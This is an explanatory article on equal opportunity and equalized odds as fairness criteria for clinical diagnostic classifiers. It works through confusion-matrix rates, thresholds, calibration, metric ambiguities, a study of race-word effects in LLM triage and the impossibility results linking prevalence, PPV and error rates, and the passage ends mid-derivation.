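# Equal opportunity and equalized odds as definitions of fairness in clinical AI

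## How are a diagnostic classifier's mistakes counted?

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that uses data about a patient, such as a mammogram, a chest X-ray or a health record, to classify the patient as likely or unlikely to have a disease. All such programs make mistakes, and they may make more among women than among men, or among Black patients than among white patients. Equal opportunity and equalized odds are two definitions of fairness that researchers use to judge such differences. Equal opportunity concerns the share of sick patients whom the classifier detects. Equalized odds concerns both that share and the share of healthy patients whom it flags by mistake. Both shares are ordinary medical statistics that doctors also use to judge blood tests and X-ray readings.

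### From a score to a flag

A classifier usually starts by computing a score that is higher for patients who are more likely to have the disease. *A tutorial on fairness in machine learning in healthcare* (Gao, Chou and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "risk score" for a score that estimates the probability of disease. Someone then chooses a threshold, and the program flags every patient whose score is above it. Neither step requires AI. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of body mass index, a score anyone can work out from height and weight. A rule that treats everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes is a classifier, though probably not a very accurate one.

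What happens after a flag depends on the health service. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening with 105,934 participants, a commercial program scored the mammograms of about half the women from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 were still read by one radiologist, and those with a 10 were read by two. In tuberculosis programs the threshold can matter more because, as the review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* explains, it determines who gets a confirmatory test at all.

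### The four outcomes

Take a group of 10,000 people, group H, of whom 1,000 have a disease. A classifier flags 900 of the 1,000 sick people. It also flags 900 of the 9,000 healthy ones. Every person in the group then falls into one of four cells:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives) | 900 (false positives, or false alarms) | 1,800 |
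| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives, or missed cases) | 8,100 (true negatives) | 8,200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

All the rates in the fairness debate are fractions made from these cells. They differ mainly in which people make up the denominator.

| Rate | Counted among | In group H |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate | everybody | 1,000 of 10,000 = 10 percent |
| Sensitivity, or true positive rate (TPR) | the sick | 900 of 1,000 = 90 percent |
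| False negative rate (FNR) | the sick | 100 of 1,000 = 10 percent |
| False positive rate (FPR) | the healthy | 900 of 9,000 = 10 percent |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | the flagged | 900 of 1,800 = 50 percent |

Medical papers often report specificity, the share of healthy people the test does not flag, instead of the false positive rate. The two add up to 100 percent, so specificity in group H is 90 percent.

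It is easy to confuse sensitivity with PPV. The same 900 detected patients are the numerator of both, yet one figure is 90 percent and the other 50. A person in group H who hears that the test "catches 90 percent of cases" and then receives a flag has an even chance of being healthy. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, point out that PPV is often the more meaningful figure in the clinic, since the doctor and patient know the test result and want to know about the disease. They also give the formula that connects the rates:

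PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

For group H, PPV is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50 percent. PPV depends on prevalence, so it can differ between two groups even when sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same.

Overall accuracy, the share of all people whom the classifier sorts correctly, is of little help here. The classifier gets 9,000 of the 10,000 people in group H right, but so would a program that never flagged anybody and so missed every case. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) gives a similar example of a disease that affects 1 percent of patients, where flagging nobody gives 99 percent accuracy and a sensitivity of zero.

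To fill in the table, researchers have to know who was really sick. They normally rely on a "gold standard", a reference test such as a biopsy that they treat as correct. In a screening program, mostly flagged people get that test. Missed cases are found only when symptoms appear or a later screen detects them, so a study without follow-up would count too few of them and report too high a sensitivity. The MASAI researchers therefore waited for interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported a sensitivity of 80.5 percent with AI support and 73.8 percent with the standard reading by two radiologists. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both arms, which is a false positive rate of 1.5 percent. The results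 for the AI-supported arm are for radiologists working with the software, not for the software alone.

### Moving the threshold

A classifier's sensitivity depends partly on the threshold the clinic chooses for flagging people. If the clinic lowers the threshold, the classifier flags more people, both sick and healthy, so missed cases fall and false alarms rise. Raising it has the opposite effect.

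Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this with PSA density, a test for prostate cancer. PSA density is the level of a protein in the blood divided by the volume of the prostate, and a high value suggests cancer. In a study of 2,162 biopsied men, 499 had clinically significant cancer and 1,663 did not. The table gives the results at three thresholds. The numbers of men at 0.05 and 0.15 are approximate because they were calculated from the published percentages.

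| Threshold (ng/mL/cc) | Sensitivity | FPR | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.6 percent | 97 percent | about 2 | about 1,610 |
| 0.08 | 98 percent | 84 percent | 10 | 1,400 |
| 0.15 | 72 percent | 43 percent | about 140 | about 715 |

Every row uses the same test, but raising the threshold from 0.08 to 0.15 would spare nearly 700 men an unnecessary biopsy and miss about 130 more cancers.

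The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a classifier performs at every possible threshold. It plots the false positive rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side, both from 0 to 100 percent. At a very high threshold the classifier flags nobody, which puts it in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, each sick person flagged moves the point up and each healthy person flagged moves it right, until the classifier flags everybody and the point reaches the top right corner. A coin toss flags sick and healthy people at equal rates, so its curve is a straight diagonal. A good classifier's curve rises steeply at first and bows toward the top left corner, where a classifier would find every case with no false alarms. The classifier in group H has a false positive rate of 10 percent and a sensitivity of 90 percent. The PSA density test, at 43 percent and 72 percent,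 is much closer to the diagonal.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen sick person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every sick person scores higher than every healthy one.

Better software can raise a classifier's whole curve, while changing the threshold only moves the classifier along it. The Stop TB Partnership, an international tuberculosis organization, has published preliminary figures for two versions of CAD4TB, a program that scores chest X-rays for signs of the disease. With version 6, lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 raised sensitivity from 80 to 97 percent but cut the share of laboratory tests saved from 55 to 30 percent. Version 7 at a threshold of 60 saved the same 55 percent of tests as version 6 at 70, with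 a sensitivity of 88 percent instead of 80.

### Calibration

A score of 60 evidently meant different things in the two versions of CAD4TB. That would be a defect in a score that is supposed to be a probability. A risk score is calibrated if its estimates match the actual rates of disease, so that among patients with an estimated risk of 10 percent, 10 in 100 have the disease or go on to develop it.

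*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two scores for the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, on two million patients in the United Kingdom. The two ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham score overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20 percent, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham score would select 206. An ROC curve cannot show this overestimation, because it depends only on the order in which a score ranks people.

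### What the mistakes cost

A missed case delays diagnosis. In *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis in women*, Duijm, van der Veer and colleagues (2025) reviewed two decades of Dutch screening, in which radiologists read the mammograms without AI. They found 992 cancers that the readers should have caught one round earlier, about two years before the diagnosis. Of the invasive tumors in this group, 23.2 percent were larger than 20 millimeters, compared with 18.2 percent of those that had not been missed earlier. Another 345 missed cancers were diagnosed between rounds. Of the women with these cancers, 42.6 percent had a mastectomy, compared with 30.2 percent of women whose cancers were also diagnosed between rounds but had not been missed.

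The evidence that a delay affects survival is less clear than the evidence that it leads to heavier treatment. Five-year survival was practically the same for the 992 women as for women with no delay (93.8 and 93.9 percent), and among women with interval cancers, survival did not differ significantly by whether a reader had missed the tumor. These figures do not prove that a delay is harmless, because the study counted deaths from any cause and a tumor that is not found until the next screen two years later is probably slow-growing.

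A false alarm leads to more imaging, sometimes a biopsy, and worry in the meantime. It can also keep people away from later screening, so some false alarms may lead to missed cancers. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024) covered 3.5 million American mammograms from women without breast cancer, about one in ten of which had produced a false alarm. After a clear result, 76.9 percent of women returned for their next screening. The return rate was 1.9 percentage points lower after a false alarm that led only to extra imaging, 10 points lower after one that led to a biopsy recommendation, and 15.9 points lower after one that led to advice to return early for a follow-up.

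Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each detected case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Experts often recommend advanced surgery from a risk of 10 percent upward. If the model is calibrated, one in ten women at exactly that risk has cancer, so the surgeon accepts nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Clinicians in different countries favored thresholds from 5 percent (19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) to 40 percent (three for every two). The relative weight they gave the two mistakes therefore differed more than twelvefold.

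The right balance depends on where in a patient's care the classifier is used. Screening looks for disease in apparently healthy people; the British guide *NHS screening explained* compares it to a sieve that most people pass through. Triage sorts patients, or their images, by who needs the next test or the quickest attention. Confirmatory diagnosis settles whether a person has the disease, and treatment follows from it. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommends tests with high sensitivity for screening healthy people and high specificity for diagnosing people suspected of having the disease. Sensitivity matters more in screening because a further test can correct a false alarm, but a person whose disease is missed usually isn't tested again until the next screening round or the first symptoms.

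### From one group to several

The counts so far cover group H as a whole. To examine fairness, researchers fill in the same table separately for each of several groups, usually defined by sex, race or age. A group fairness criterion names one or more of the rates and requires them to be equal in all the groups. Anyone who has the four counts for each group can check this without knowing how the classifier works. The people being compared depend on the rate. Sensitivity is compared among the sick people in each group, the false positive rate among the healthy people, and PPV among the people who received a flag.

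## What exactly does each definition require?

Both definitions come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which used loans, college places and promotions as examples and tested the definitions on American credit scores. Fairness in clinical prediction now usually means one or the other, according to the review *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* (2025). The formulas apply to patients unchanged, but the reasoning behind equal opportunity needs more care because it starts from an outcome that people want, such as repaying a loan.

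### The two definitions

Hardt and colleagues use three variables. Y is the true outcome, here 1 for a person who has the disease and 0 for a person who does not. Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the classifier's output, 1 for a flag and 0 for no flag. A is the protected attribute, such as sex or race, which divides people into groups. Equalized odds requires Ŷ and A to be independent conditional on Y. In other words, among people who are all sick, or all healthy, the chance of a flag does not depend on the group. For two groups, H and L, this gives two equations, in which Pr means probability and the vertical bar means "given that":

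(1) Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = H, Y = 1) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = L, Y = 1)

(2) Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = H, Y = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = L, Y = 0)

Equation 1 requires equal sensitivity across groups, and equation 2 requires equal false positive rates. Equalized odds requires both equations and equal opportunity requires only equation 1, so any classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies equal opportunity.

A classifier can satisfy equal opportunity without satisfying equalized odds. Group L, like group H, has 10,000 people, but only 200 of them have the disease. Suppose the classifier flags 180 of these 200 and 1,960 of the 9,800 healthy people. Its sensitivity is 90 percent in both groups, so it satisfies equal opportunity. But its false positive rate is 20 percent in group L and 10 percent in group H, so it fails equalized odds. If it flagged only 980 healthy people in group L, it would satisfy both definitions.

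A classifier with equal false positive rates but unequal sensitivity fails both definitions. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, call equal false positive rates alone (equation 2) "predictive equality".

Neither definition sets a minimum standard of quality. A perfect classifier satisfies both, but so does a program that flags nobody, since its sensitivity and false positive rate are zero in every group. Both definitions also require rates to be exactly equal in the whole population. Hardt and colleagues assume these rates are known and ignore sampling error, but a hospital has to estimate them from a limited number of patients. With 200 sick people in group L, a measured sensitivity of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between groups could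 be due to chance.

A classifier can satisfy a definition at one threshold and fail it at another. Hardt and colleagues give a stricter version of equalized odds that applies to the score and requires sick people to have the same distribution of scores in every group, and healthy people likewise. The groups then have identical ROC curves, and any common threshold gives them equal true and false positive rates.

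### Why not flag every group at the same rate?

A simpler idea of fairness is demographic parity, which requires a classifier to flag the same share of people in each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = H) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = L)

Checking demographic parity does not require knowing who is sick. Hardt and colleagues rejected it for two reasons that earlier researchers had already raised.

Demographic parity permits careless selection in one group. The classifier flags 1,800 people in group H, or 18 percent. If it flagged 1,800 people in group L at random, it would satisfy demographic parity but find only about 36 of the 200 sick people there. Hardt and colleagues point out that something like this can happen without ill will when developers have little training data for a group.

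The other reason is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. Such a classifier would flag only the sick people, who number 1,000 in group H (10 percent) and 200 in group L (2 percent). To equalize these shares, it would have to flag 800 healthy people in group L, miss 800 sick people in group H, or do some of both. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) likewise observes that clinicians do not need a program to predict an illness equally often in men and women, because its prevalence may differ between them.

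The table compares three classifiers. In group H, each has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, and flags 18 percent of people.

| People flagged in group L | Sensitivity in L | FPR in L | Share flagged in L | Definitions satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 sick, 980 healthy | 90 percent | 10 percent | 11.6 percent | Equal opportunity, equalized odds |
| 180 sick, 1,960 healthy | 90 percent | 20 percent | 21.4 percent | Equal opportunity |
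| 36 sick, 1,764 healthy | 18 percent | 18 percent | 18 percent | Demographic parity |

Some papers use more abstract names for these ideas. Grazioso and colleagues follow a textbook that Hardt co-wrote, in which demographic parity is a form of "independence" and equalized odds is a form of "separation". Predictive parity, which requires equal PPV, is a form of "sufficiency".

### From loans to diagnoses

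Hardt and colleagues introduce equal opportunity by calling Y = 1 the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan. People who would repay should have the same chance of getting a loan whatever their group, and the definition requires nothing for people who would default. This wording is confusing in a medical paper because a disease is not an advantage. *Challenges in Reducing Bias Using Post-Processing Fairness for Breast Cancer Stage Classification* (2024) repeats the examples of loans, college admission and promotion, and describes equal opportunity as a criterion for "the advantaged group". A reader could easily take that to mean white patients, but the original phrase refers to everyone with the outcome Y = 1.

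Equal opportunity still makes sense in medicine. A flag gives a sick patient access to the next test, much as approval gives a creditworthy applicant a loan, so the relevant comparison is among people who need care. In *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*, Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) applied the definition this way to models that predict depression from data such as income, lifestyle and medical history. They coded depression as Y = 1 and, with the support of the clinicians on the project, chose equal sensitivity as their main goal. They reasoned, as is usual in screening, that clinicians can correct a false alarm, but a missed patient may get no treatment.

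The comparison with lending works less well for false positives. A borrower who defaults has at least received the money, and the lender bears much of the loss, whereas a healthy patient with a false alarm gets worry and unnecessary tests. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) calls decisions such as loans "polar", because one answer is always better for the person concerned. Most diagnoses are not polar, since the patient and the doctor both want an accurate answer. Some decisions in medicine are polar, such as allocating scarce organs, where every patient wants a high priority, and screening for child abuse, where every parent wants a low score. Dropping equation 2 in lending may therefore allow one group to get more loans that its members cannot repay, while dropping it in diagnosis may allow one group to have more needless biopsies.

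### When "positive" means healthy

Researchers also have to check which outcome their data count as positive. Chest X-ray datasets often include the label "no finding", which means that the image shows no abnormality. With this label, Y = 1 is a healthy patient, and a false positive is a sick patient whom the classifier declares healthy. Let Y and Ŷ refer to disease as before, and let Y′ = 1 − Y and Ŷ′ = 1 − Ŷ refer to "no finding". Then:

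Pr(Ŷ′ = 1 | Y′ = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1) = 1 − sensitivity

The false positive rate for "no finding" is the share of sick patients whom the classifier misses, also called the underdiagnosis rate. If sick patients in every group should have the same chance of detection, this rate must be equal across groups.

The classifier with extra false alarms in group L shows what can go wrong. It makes the same mistakes in the upper and lower halves of this table, and only the label differs.

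| Label counted as positive | Rate | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | True positive rate | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| Disease | False positive rate | 10 percent | 20 percent |
| "No finding" | True positive rate | 90 percent | 80 percent |
| "No finding" | False positive rate | 10 percent | 10 percent |

The classifier finds 90 percent of the sick people in both groups, but someone who applied equation 1 mechanically to "no finding" would compare 90 percent with 80 percent and conclude that it violates equal opportunity. Equalized odds does not depend on the label in this way, because it requires both rates to match and swapping the labels only swaps equations 1 and 2.

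*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) reports that a classifier trained to predict "no finding" had lower specificity but higher recall (sensitivity) for Black patients than for white patients. Because "no finding" was the positive class, this means the classifier missed disease in a larger share of sick Black patients and gave false alarms to a smaller share of healthy Black patients.

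The same problem arises with models for medication treatment of opioid addiction. Wang and colleagues trained one model to predict early dropout and another to predict staying in treatment for more than 180 days. Suppose a clinic wants to offer extra support to patients who are likely to leave. Equal access to that support requires equal true positive rates with the dropout model but equal false positive rates with the 180-day model, because a false positive in the second model is a patient who was predicted to stay but leaves.

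### How do researchers measure the gap?

Measured rates are rarely exactly equal, so researchers report how far apart they are. Dang and colleagues use the equal opportunity difference and the average odds difference, while Wang and colleagues use the equalized odds difference and two ratios. The last column of the table gives each measure for the classifier with 90 percent sensitivity in both groups and false positive rates of 10 and 20 percent.

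| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity difference | Highest sensitivity minus lowest | 0 |
| Equalized odds difference | The gap in sensitivity or the gap in FPR, whichever is larger | 10 points |
| Average odds difference | Add sensitivity and FPR in each group, then halve the gap between the highest and lowest sums | 5 points |
| Equal opportunity ratio | Lowest sensitivity divided by highest | 1 |
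| Predictive equality ratio | Lowest FPR divided by highest | 0.5 |

Dang and colleagues subtract the higher value from the lower, so their differences are zero or negative, but the size of the gap is the same.

The average odds difference can hide a violation of equalized odds. Suppose one group has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, while another has rates of 80 and 20 percent. Patients in the second group are worse off on both measures, but each group's rates add up to 100 percent, so the average odds difference is zero. The equalized odds difference is 10 percentage points. Ratios have a different drawback when rates are low. False positive rates of 1 and 2 percent give the same ratio, 0.5, as rates of 10 and 20 percent, although the smaller gap affects far fewer healthy people.

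The abbreviation "EOD" is also ambiguous. Dang and colleagues use it for the equal opportunity difference, as does *Architectural Design of a Blockchain-Enabled, Federated Learning Platform for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), another health care study. Wang and colleagues use it for the equalized odds difference. The classifier in the table therefore has an EOD of 0 or 10 points, depending on the definition.

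Some papers also mix up the definitions. In *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022) describe equal opportunity as stronger than equalized odds because they think equal opportunity requires every group to have the same ROC curve. That is actually a requirement of equalized odds for scores. Their table of formulas is correct and shows that equal opportunity is the weaker requirement, as Dang and colleagues also say.

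In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, a large study of X-ray, skin and eye images, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured gaps between groups in false positive rates for "no finding" and false negative rates for diseases. Both rates capture missed disease. They correctly wrote that equality in these rates amounts to equality of opportunity, since a gap in false negative rates is the same size as the gap in sensitivity. In the next sentence, however, they wrote that they had chosen to study equalized odds. Their main fairness gap does not include false alarms, which they reported separately, so a reader who took it for an equalized odds gap would misread it.

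### What do the error rates leave out?

Even a correctly measured gap between groups does not show what caused it, because both definitions use only the true outcome, the prediction and the group. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious" because they ignore what information the classifier used and how that information relates to the outcome. Hardt and colleagues constructed two scores that no oblivious test can tell apart, although most people would judge them differently.

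In scenario I, a score combines a feature directly related to the outcome, such as an insurance applicant's driving record, with one that only reveals the applicant's group, such as the languages spoken at home. The language improves the prediction because the outcome is more common in one group, but Hardt and colleagues say that using it looks like profiling. A medical version would be a lung cancer score that adds points for ethnicity to the result of a blood test. In scenario II, a score uses a single feature that itself determines the chance of the outcome, such as a loan applicant's income. Income differs between the groups, but the group has no separate effect on the outcome. A medical version would be a lung cancer score based only on years of smoking, where one group smokes more.

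Hardt and colleagues chose the numbers so that both scores have the same statistical relationship to the outcome and the group. The outcome occurs in 88 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other. At a risk threshold of 50 percent, sensitivity is 98 percent in the group with more cases and 50 percent in the other, and the false positive rates are 50 and 2 percent, respectively. These figures are identical in the two scenarios, so both scores violate equalized odds to the same degree.

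The remedies are nearly opposite, however. In scenario I, a developer can satisfy equalized odds by removing the language from the score. In scenario II, the score contains no separate information about the group, so the developer would have to add some and treat people with the same income differently, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination". Inspecting the features does not show which scenario applies unless the causal relationships are known. Paulus and Kent, writing about medicine, regard causal definitions of fairness as the most rigorous, but say that observational data cannot establish the causes without unverifiable assumptions. Hardt and colleagues accordingly treat a gap in rates as a reason to investigate rather than proof of unfairness, and they do not regard equal rates as proof of fairness.

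Both definitions also assume that the recorded outcome is correct. Paulus and Kent note that doctors look for thyroid and breast cancer more in affluent communities, so records exaggerate how much more common these cancers are there. A classifier could therefore find the same share of recorded cancers in rich and poor areas but miss a larger share of the actual cancers in poor areas.

A system may also change its decision because of a patient's race. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested for this directly in language models that made triage decisions. The study used versions of 120 real emergency cases that differed only in a word for race, so that "a 47-year-old male" became "a 47-year-old Black male". Five copies of a model rated each version from 1 (most urgent) to 5, read some or all of one another's answers, and revised their own. A final step combined the answers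 into one decision. The study tested five models with four ways of sharing answers, for a total of 20 setups.

In all 20 setups, the average decision was more urgent for the Black version than for the white version. The gaps were small, between about 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 would result if 5 patients in 100 moved up one level. Each setup ran three times, and the average decision was more urgent for the Black version in 57 of the 60 runs, with no difference in the other 3.

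The three researchers emphasize that measuring accuracy did not reveal this. In the 60 cases they used to check accuracy, the average error for the Black and white versions differed by at most 0.044 of a level in any setup. That is about as large as many of the triage gaps, so the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. They also did not test equalized odds, which would probably have detected the shift in this experiment. Both versions describe the same patients with the same true outcomes, so if a hospital counted level 1 or 2 as a flag and the Black versions received more flags, their sensitivity or false positive rate would have to be higher.

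Hospital data do not contain such pairs, because Black and white patients in a real emergency department differ in age, illness and medical history. A system might underestimate the urgency of Black patients' symptoms but rate patients as more urgent when their records include the word "Black". The two effects could cancel out, leaving error rates equal even though the word influenced individual decisions. Detecting that influence requires changing the word and running the system again. This tests counterfactual fairness, which Xu and colleagues describe as requiring that a prediction would have been the same if the patient had belonged to another group. Swapping a word covers only part of that requirement, since belonging to another group might also have changed the patient's health. The swap also can't be done on an X-ray, which contains no such word.

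Deleting the word that gives the patient's race from the start eliminates the gap, because the Black and white versions become identical. When the researchers deleted it just before the final step, the gap changed by at most about 0.02, because the earlier assessments already reflected it. Telling the models to set stereotypes aside made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 setups. Even early deletion has a limit, since real records can contain other clues to a patient's race. Hardt and colleagues had already rejected "fairness through unawareness", which means leaving out the protected attribute, for that reason.

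## What happens when the disease is more common in one group?

Many diseases are more common in one group than in another. In groups H and L, for example, prevalence is 10 percent and 2 percent. A classifier can still satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds, but it may then have to violate other definitions of fairness that also sound reasonable. In 2016 and 2017, several researchers proved which definitions conflict, and most of the proofs need only the four outcome counts and school algebra.

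### Equal error rates, unequal PPV

This table adds PPV to the counts for the classifier described earlier that satisfies equalized odds.

| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 1,000 | 200 |
| Healthy people | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Sick people flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Healthy people flagged | 900 | 980 |
| Sensitivity | 90 percent | 90 percent |
| False positive rate | 10 percent | 10 percent |
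| PPV | 50 percent | 15.5 percent |

Half of the flagged people in group H are sick, compared with fewer than one in six in group L. Group L has 49 healthy people for every sick one and group H has only 9, so the same false positive rate produces many more false alarms for each detected case in group L. A doctor who knows these figures has good reason to take a flag more seriously in group H.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that shows how prevalence ties these rates together. To derive it, count the false alarms for each detected case. Among flagged people, this ratio is (1 − PPV) / PPV. It can also be worked out from the error rates. If p is the prevalence, false alarms make up a share FPR × (1 − p) of the whole group, and detected cases a share TPR × p. The two calculations must give the same ratio:

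(1 − PPV) / PPV = FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p)

Solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

The factor p / (1 − p) is the number of sick people per healthy person, which is 1/9 in group H and 1/49 in group L. Developers cannot change it by adjusting the classifier. If it differs between two groups, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ, unless there are no false alarms.

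### Which rates can be equal together?

Chouldechova lists three ways to deal with this, each of which keeps two of the rates equal and lets the third differ. Applied to groups H and L, they look like this:

| Rate that differs | Sensitivity (H, L) | FPR (H, L) | PPV (H, L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 90, 90 percent | 10, 10 percent | 50, 15.5 percent |
| FPR | 90, 90 percent | 10, 1.8 percent | 50, 50 percent |
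| Sensitivity | 9, 49 percent | 1, 1 percent | 50, 50 percent |

The middle row shows that a classifier can satisfy both equal opportunity and predictive parity. To do so, it would have to flag only 180 healthy people in group L instead of 980, a false positive rate of 1.8 percent. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, prove the general case and warn that a large difference in prevalence requires a large difference in false positive rates.

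The identity only shows which combinations are arithmetically possible. Raising the threshold in group L would reduce false alarms, but it would also reduce sensitivity. To reach a false positive rate of 1.8 percent while still finding 90 percent of cases, the classifier would have to be much better at telling sick from healthy people in group L than in group H. If it is equally good in both, so that the groups have the same ROC curve, equal sensitivity normally means equal false positive rates, and PPV has to differ. A developer could still get predictive parity by making the classifier worse in group H, without helping either group. With 4,900 false alarms in group H instead of 900, PPV would be 15.5 percent in both groups.

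The last row, where PPV and the false positive rate are both equal, is worse because sensitivity in group H must then be 9/49 of that in group L. Even if a classifier found every case in group L, it could find no more than 18 percent of cases in group H, where the disease is more common. Chouldechova thinks it is generally undesirable for either error rate to differ between groups, and suggests that unequal PPV may be the best choice, at least in some cases.

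Equalized odds requires the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group, so neither can be adjusted to offset a difference in prevalence. Garg and colleagues conclude that it is compatible with predictive parity only if prevalence is equal or prediction is perfect. That is slightly too strict, because a classifier that misses half the cases in every group but has no false positives satisfies both definitions. Its PPV is 100 percent in each group, though few screening tests come close to having no false positives.

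These results came out of a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to have been rated high risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both races. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be true. Because 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants in the data reoffended, a program with equal PPV could not also have equal error rates.

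The same arithmetic applies to radiologists and software. Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, apply it to diagnosis and conclude that developers have to decide which mistakes matter more, since prevalence is rarely equal across groups and no classifier is perfect.

Miconi (2017) argues in *The impossibility of "fairness"* that making a classifier more accurate tends to make the definitions more compatible. That is true in the long run, but the gap in PPV can grow before it shrinks. In this table, sensitivity stays at 90 percent in both groups and the false positive rate falls.

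| FPR in both groups | PPV in H | PPV in L | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 15.5 percent | 34 points |
| 5 percent | 67 percent | 27 percent | 40 points |
| 1 percent | 91 percent | 65 percent | 26 points |
| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 95 percent | 4 points |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 10 to 5 percent helps patients in both groups, but it widens the gap in PPV, so someone who tracked only that gap would think the classifier had become less fair. By contrast, the gap in false alarms per detected case halves, with the number falling from 1 to 0.5 in group H and from 5.4 to 2.7 in group L.

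### Why can't calibrated risks be balanced?

A similar conflict affects risk scores before anyone chooses a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, studied three conditions, with medical testing as one of their motivating examples:

- Calibration within groups: the risk scores are calibrated in each group separately.
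- Balance for the positive class: sick people have the same average risk score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: healthy people have the same average risk score in both groups.

The two balance conditions together are a version of equalized odds for average scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same prevalence or the data allow perfect prediction.

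The proof adds up everyone's risk. If 100 people each have a calibrated risk of 30 percent, then 30 of them are sick, and their risks also add up to 30. The same holds at every other score, so the risks in a whole group add up to the number of sick people in it. That is 1,000 in group H and 200 in group L. Let y be the average risk score of sick people and x the average risk score of healthy people. If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in the two groups, which gives two equations:

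Group H: 1,000y + 9,000x = 1,000, or y + 9x = 1

Group L: 200y + 9,800x = 200, or y + 49x = 1

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 40x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Every healthy person therefore has a risk score of 0, and every sick person has a score of 100 percent. If prevalence were the same in both groups, the two equations would be identical and have many other solutions.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can meet all three conditions, even approximately, only if it is close to perfect or the groups have nearly the same prevalence.

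### How much of equalized odds can a calibrated score keep?

In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) relaxed equalized odds while keeping calibration. They found that a calibrated score can satisfy one constraint on the errors but not two.

The equations for groups H and L, rewritten as 1 − y = 9x and 1 − y = 49x, show why. Pleiss and colleagues treat x as a false positive rate for scores, because it measures how much risk the model wrongly assigns to healthy people, and 1 − y as a false negative rate, because it measures how far sick people's scores fall short of 100 percent. On a graph with x along the bottom and 1 − y up the side, every calibrated score for group H lies on a line through the origin with a slope of 9. For group L the slope is 49. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, and the lines meet only at the origin, where prediction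 is perfect. Equal false negative rates require only that both groups be at the same height, which the two lines can reach at different values of x.

Meeting even this one constraint can be costly. Suppose sick people have an average risk score of 40 percent in group H and 20 percent in group L. Pleiss and colleagues assume that developers have already made both models as good as they can, so the only remaining option is to make the scores in group H less informative. Their method picks people in that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's prevalence, 10 percent. If it does this for two thirds of group H, the average score of sick people there falls to 20 percent:

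1/3 × 40 percent + 2/3 × 10 percent = 20 percent

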